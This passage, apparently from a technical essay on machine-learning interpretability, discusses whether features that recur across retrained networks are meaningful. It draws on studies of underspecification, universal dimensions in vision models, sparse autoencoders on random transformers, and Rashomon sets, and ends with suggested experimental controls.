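Some recurring shortcuts are easy to see. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they considered cancerous. The ink may reflect information missing from the rest of the image, in which case the best possible classifier for those images would use it. Retrained copies should therefore learn the same shortcut, and intersecting their features would keep the ink detector.

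D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and contrast it with underspecification, where the training data allow many equally accurate solutions. In that case, networks that differ only in seed can learn different shortcuts, and intersection can remove a shortcut that only some of them learn. This is a clear advantage over studying a single network. Intersection would remove the ink detector only if the ensemble included a network trained on images without ink.

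### Agreement between untrained networks

Networks can even agree before they have learned anything. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models with different architectures, training data and objectives. Each model processed the same 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, the researchers made a table *S* of the similarity between every two photographs and approximated it by

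$$S\approx WW^{\mathsf T},\qquad W\ge 0$$

where *W* has one row per photograph and 50 columns. Each column is a dimension, which might have high values for pictures of food, for example. Since the rows refer to the same photographs in every model, the columns are directly comparable.

Mahner and colleagues paired the dimensions of every two models one to one, using the squared cosine *s* as the similarity. Columns without negative entries always look somewhat alike, so the researchers shuffled the photographs in one model 1,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the resulting scores, *a*, as the level to beat. The adjusted score is

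$$\max\left(0,\;\frac{s-a}{1-a}\right)$$

and a dimension's universality is its average adjusted score over the other 161 models. The highest universality was 0.54. Repeating the factorisation on the same model gave a median of 0.84, which is a rough upper limit for agreement between different models.

They then applied the method to networks with random weights, covering all 79 distinct architectures in the set, and to two simpler controls:

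| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Raw pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |

The untrained networks agreed with one another (a score of 0.223) about as much as the trained ones did. Agreement alone is therefore not evidence of learning, since similar architectures can turn the same photographs into similar dimensions. But the trained models' dimensions hardly matched those of untrained networks (0.047), so they weren't simply a product of the architecture. An untrained control needs both comparisons to show how easily agreement arises without training and whether training changed the dimensions.

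Mahner and colleagues also used each model's dimensions to predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area, of two macaques. Trained models with more universal dimensions made better predictions, with a correlation of 0.74. Among untrained networks the correlation was only 0.06, so their agreement had little relation to how well they predicted the brain recordings.

The contrast between trained and untrained networks was much weaker for human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out. Universality correlated with accuracy on this task at 0.76 for trained networks and 0.67 for untrained ones. The untrained networks' average accuracy was only 0.352, barely above the 0.333 expected from guessing. Still, the result suggests that architecture and image statistics alone can produce some shared dimensions that matter for behaviour.

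#### Universal dimensions and importance

The study also provides some of the best evidence that recurring features are worth looking for. People who viewed the top images for each dimension found no common property for 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal ones. The more universal half of each model's dimensions also predicted brain activity and human judgments better than the other half.

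Universality had almost no relation to importance, measured by how much removing a dimension worsened the approximation of *S*. The median correlation between the two within a model was only 0.08, so model-specific dimensions contributed about as much to a model's similarity structure as universal ones did. In SAEs on GPT-2, however, Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features had little effect. The studies used different models, kinds of unit and measures of importance, so neither result supports a general rule.

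### Dictionaries trained on random transformers

SAEs find describable features even in language models with random weights, so a feature with a clear description may still be an artefact. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its untrained starting point and with two copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One copy kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token.

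A language model described each of 100 features per SAE, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for the random models were similar to those for the trained model. The gap was wider in small models, such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia, than in large ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token appeared. Random weights may preserve the sparse structure already present in language, or even add to it, and Heap and colleagues do not determine which.

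The features did differ in another way. If *p*ₜ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token *t*, its entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is 0 if the feature responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds evenly to eight. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones, whose features mostly responded to one token or a few. Entropy is only a rough guide to whether a feature is abstract, since the noise control also had high entropy.

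Heap and colleagues measured how well descriptions of features predict their activation, not how often the features recur. Recurrence may be the better test for telling trained networks from random ones. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, features of a random GPT-2 had usable descriptions, but few of them recurred across dictionary seeds. However, untrained vision networks also agree with each other, so recurrence will not always separate trained from random networks, and each study needs its own untrained control. Simple features need particular care because detectors for single tokens may recur even in models that have learned nothing.

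### Useful features that intersection discards

The opposite error is to dismiss a feature because it doesn't recur. Rare features are most at risk, because a network can lack one and still get almost the same test score. Suppose ten of 10,000 test images show an unusual condition. Getting all ten wrong instead of all ten right lowers a network's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Li and colleagues' four classifiers differed only in their starting weights, and their accuracies varied by 0.19 points. Some runs could therefore fail to learn a detector for the condition without anyone noticing. A strict intersection would then exclude the detector, even though other runs learned it and it might be their most important feature for those ten images.

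Intersection also discards parts that can replace one another, such as the frequencies in modular addition. It can also miss features that one run splits and another keeps whole, as when one model has a single dimension for animals and another has separate ones for birds and mammals. For such cases, Mahner and colleagues describe measuring how well a weighted sum of one model's dimensions, with no negative weights, can reproduce a single dimension from another. But a high score is harder to interpret, because many loosely related dimensions might also add up to a good approximation.

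A feature may also fail to recur because the other models did not need it. Mahner and colleagues studied four networks with the same architecture and objective but different training images. The average universality was 0.056 for the network trained on faces, 0.086 for scenes, and 0.102 and 0.106 for two varied collections of objects. The datasets also differed in size, so subject matter may not be the only cause. Still, a network trained only on faces could depend on features that few of the other models need, and photographs of everyday objects might not reveal them.

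The simplest defence of intersection is that a researcher may not be interested in the features it leaves out. Someone studying what a training procedure usually produces can reasonably set aside a mechanism found in one run, but someone responsible for that particular model cannot, because the model will use the mechanism whether or not any other model has it. Bali and colleagues suggest that unstable attention heads matter more in later layers, although their evidence is weak.

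### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues studied how much the differences between equally accurate networks matter in practice. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models with similar performance on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They made arbitrary choices differently, such as the random seed, and checked that ordinary test performance stayed about the same. They then gave the models stress tests, which come in three types:

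- Stratified tests compare performance between groups of inputs, such as patients with different skin types.
- Shifted tests use data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as images with added noise.
- Contrastive tests change one aspect of an input and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

They applied this procedure to production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In every application, models with equivalent scores on ordinary tests behaved differently in stress tests. The variation between models is important because a shared shortcut could have explained the result if all the models had become worse by the same amount.

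An invented example shows why the intersection can't always explain such differences. Let *s* and *b* be features for an animal's shape and its background, each equal to the correct class, 1 or −1, on every training image. Three runs give these outputs, and the sign of the output is the predicted class:

| Run | Output | Training images, *s* = *b* = *y* | Changed images, *s* = *y*, *b* = −*y* |
|---|---|---|---|
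| 1 | *s* | *y*, correct | *y*, correct |
| 2 | 0.8*s* + 0.2*b* | *y*, correct | 0.6*y*, correct |
| 3 | 0.2*s* + 0.8*b* | *y*, correct | −0.6*y*, wrong |

The strict intersection of all three runs contains only *s*, so it discards *b*, the feature that makes run 3 fail. Intersecting only runs 2 and 3 would keep both features but would not explain why only run 3 fails, because the two runs weight the features differently. A list of shared features needs to include how strongly each run uses them.

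Intersection is still useful here because it correctly identifies shape as the feature that every run has. In this example, the shared feature is also the more dependable one, but only by luck. If run 1 had used only *b*, the intersection would have kept the background and discarded the shape.

### Importance across all good models

Research on Rashomon sets approaches the same problem from a different direction. D'Amour and colleagues cite two examples from 2019, one by Fisher and colleagues and one by Semenova and colleagues. Instead of retraining one recipe, this approach considers every model of a given type that performs nearly as well as the best:

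$$\mathcal{F}^*=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\;R(f)\le R_{\min}+\epsilon\}$$

where *R*(*f*) is the expected error of model *f* and ε is a small tolerance. A variable's importance then becomes a range, from the model in the set that relies on it least to the one that relies on it most. If even the lowest value is well above zero, every good model of that type needs the variable.

In the example with animals, every model of the form *ws* + (1 − *w*)*b* with *w* between 0 and 1 classifies all the training images correctly. One way to measure the importance of *s* is to shuffle its values between images and count the errors. If the classes are equally common, the prediction is wrong half the time when *w* is above 0.5 and never when *w* is below 0.5. The importance of *s* therefore ranges from 0 to 50 per cent across these models, and so does that of *b*. Neither feature is necessary alone, but the pair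 is, because shuffling both independently makes every model wrong about half the time.

Recurrence across seeds is a weaker standard than recurrence across the Rashomon set. Twenty training runs sample only the solutions that one procedure tends to find, which may be a small part of that set. If training always ended with *w* near 0.8, both features would recur in every run and *s* would always look more important, although equally good models could do without it. The ensemble is the right comparison for predicting the next run of the same recipe, but the Rashomon set is better for claims about what the task requires.

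The wider set is also much harder to examine for neural networks, because a researcher would first have to match features across networks and could not search every possible network.

### Designs that strengthen the inference

The right control depends on the claim. To argue that a recurring feature is learned, a researcher should look for the same feature in untrained networks and measure how much those networks agree. Shuffling one network's inputs instead tests whether the matches depend on the networks seeing the same images or text. Mahner and colleagues' results show that untrained networks can easily pass the shuffling test.

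Claims that go beyond one training recipe need networks that vary more in data, objective and architecture. Mahner and colleagues ranked models by average universality, and the ranking changed only moderately when they used photographs of objects in cluttered scenes (a rank correlation of 0.81) or left out models from the same architectural family (0.83). However, each unusual model in an ensemble can remove features from a strict intersection. Reporting a reappearance rate for every feature, separately for each kind of change, avoids having to choose between a narrow ensemble and an almost empty list.

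Testing whether a feature is important and reliable requires interventions. Karl Li found that matched features in vision encoders can have different effects when removed, so testing one network is not enough. The tests should also include changed inputs, since a feature may have little effect on ordinary data and a large effect on other data.

The same tests can show what the discarded part does. A researcher could test the full network, then the network with only its recurring features, on both ordinary and changed inputs. Suppose the full network scores 95 per cent on ordinary inputs and 70 per cent on changed ones, and the recurring features alone score 94 per cent on ordinary inputs. The ordinary scores don't show whether the discarded part helps or harms the network when conditions change. If the recurring features alone score 85 per cent on changed inputs, the discarded part probably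 contains harmful shortcuts. If they score 50 per cent, it contains something the network needs when conditions change.
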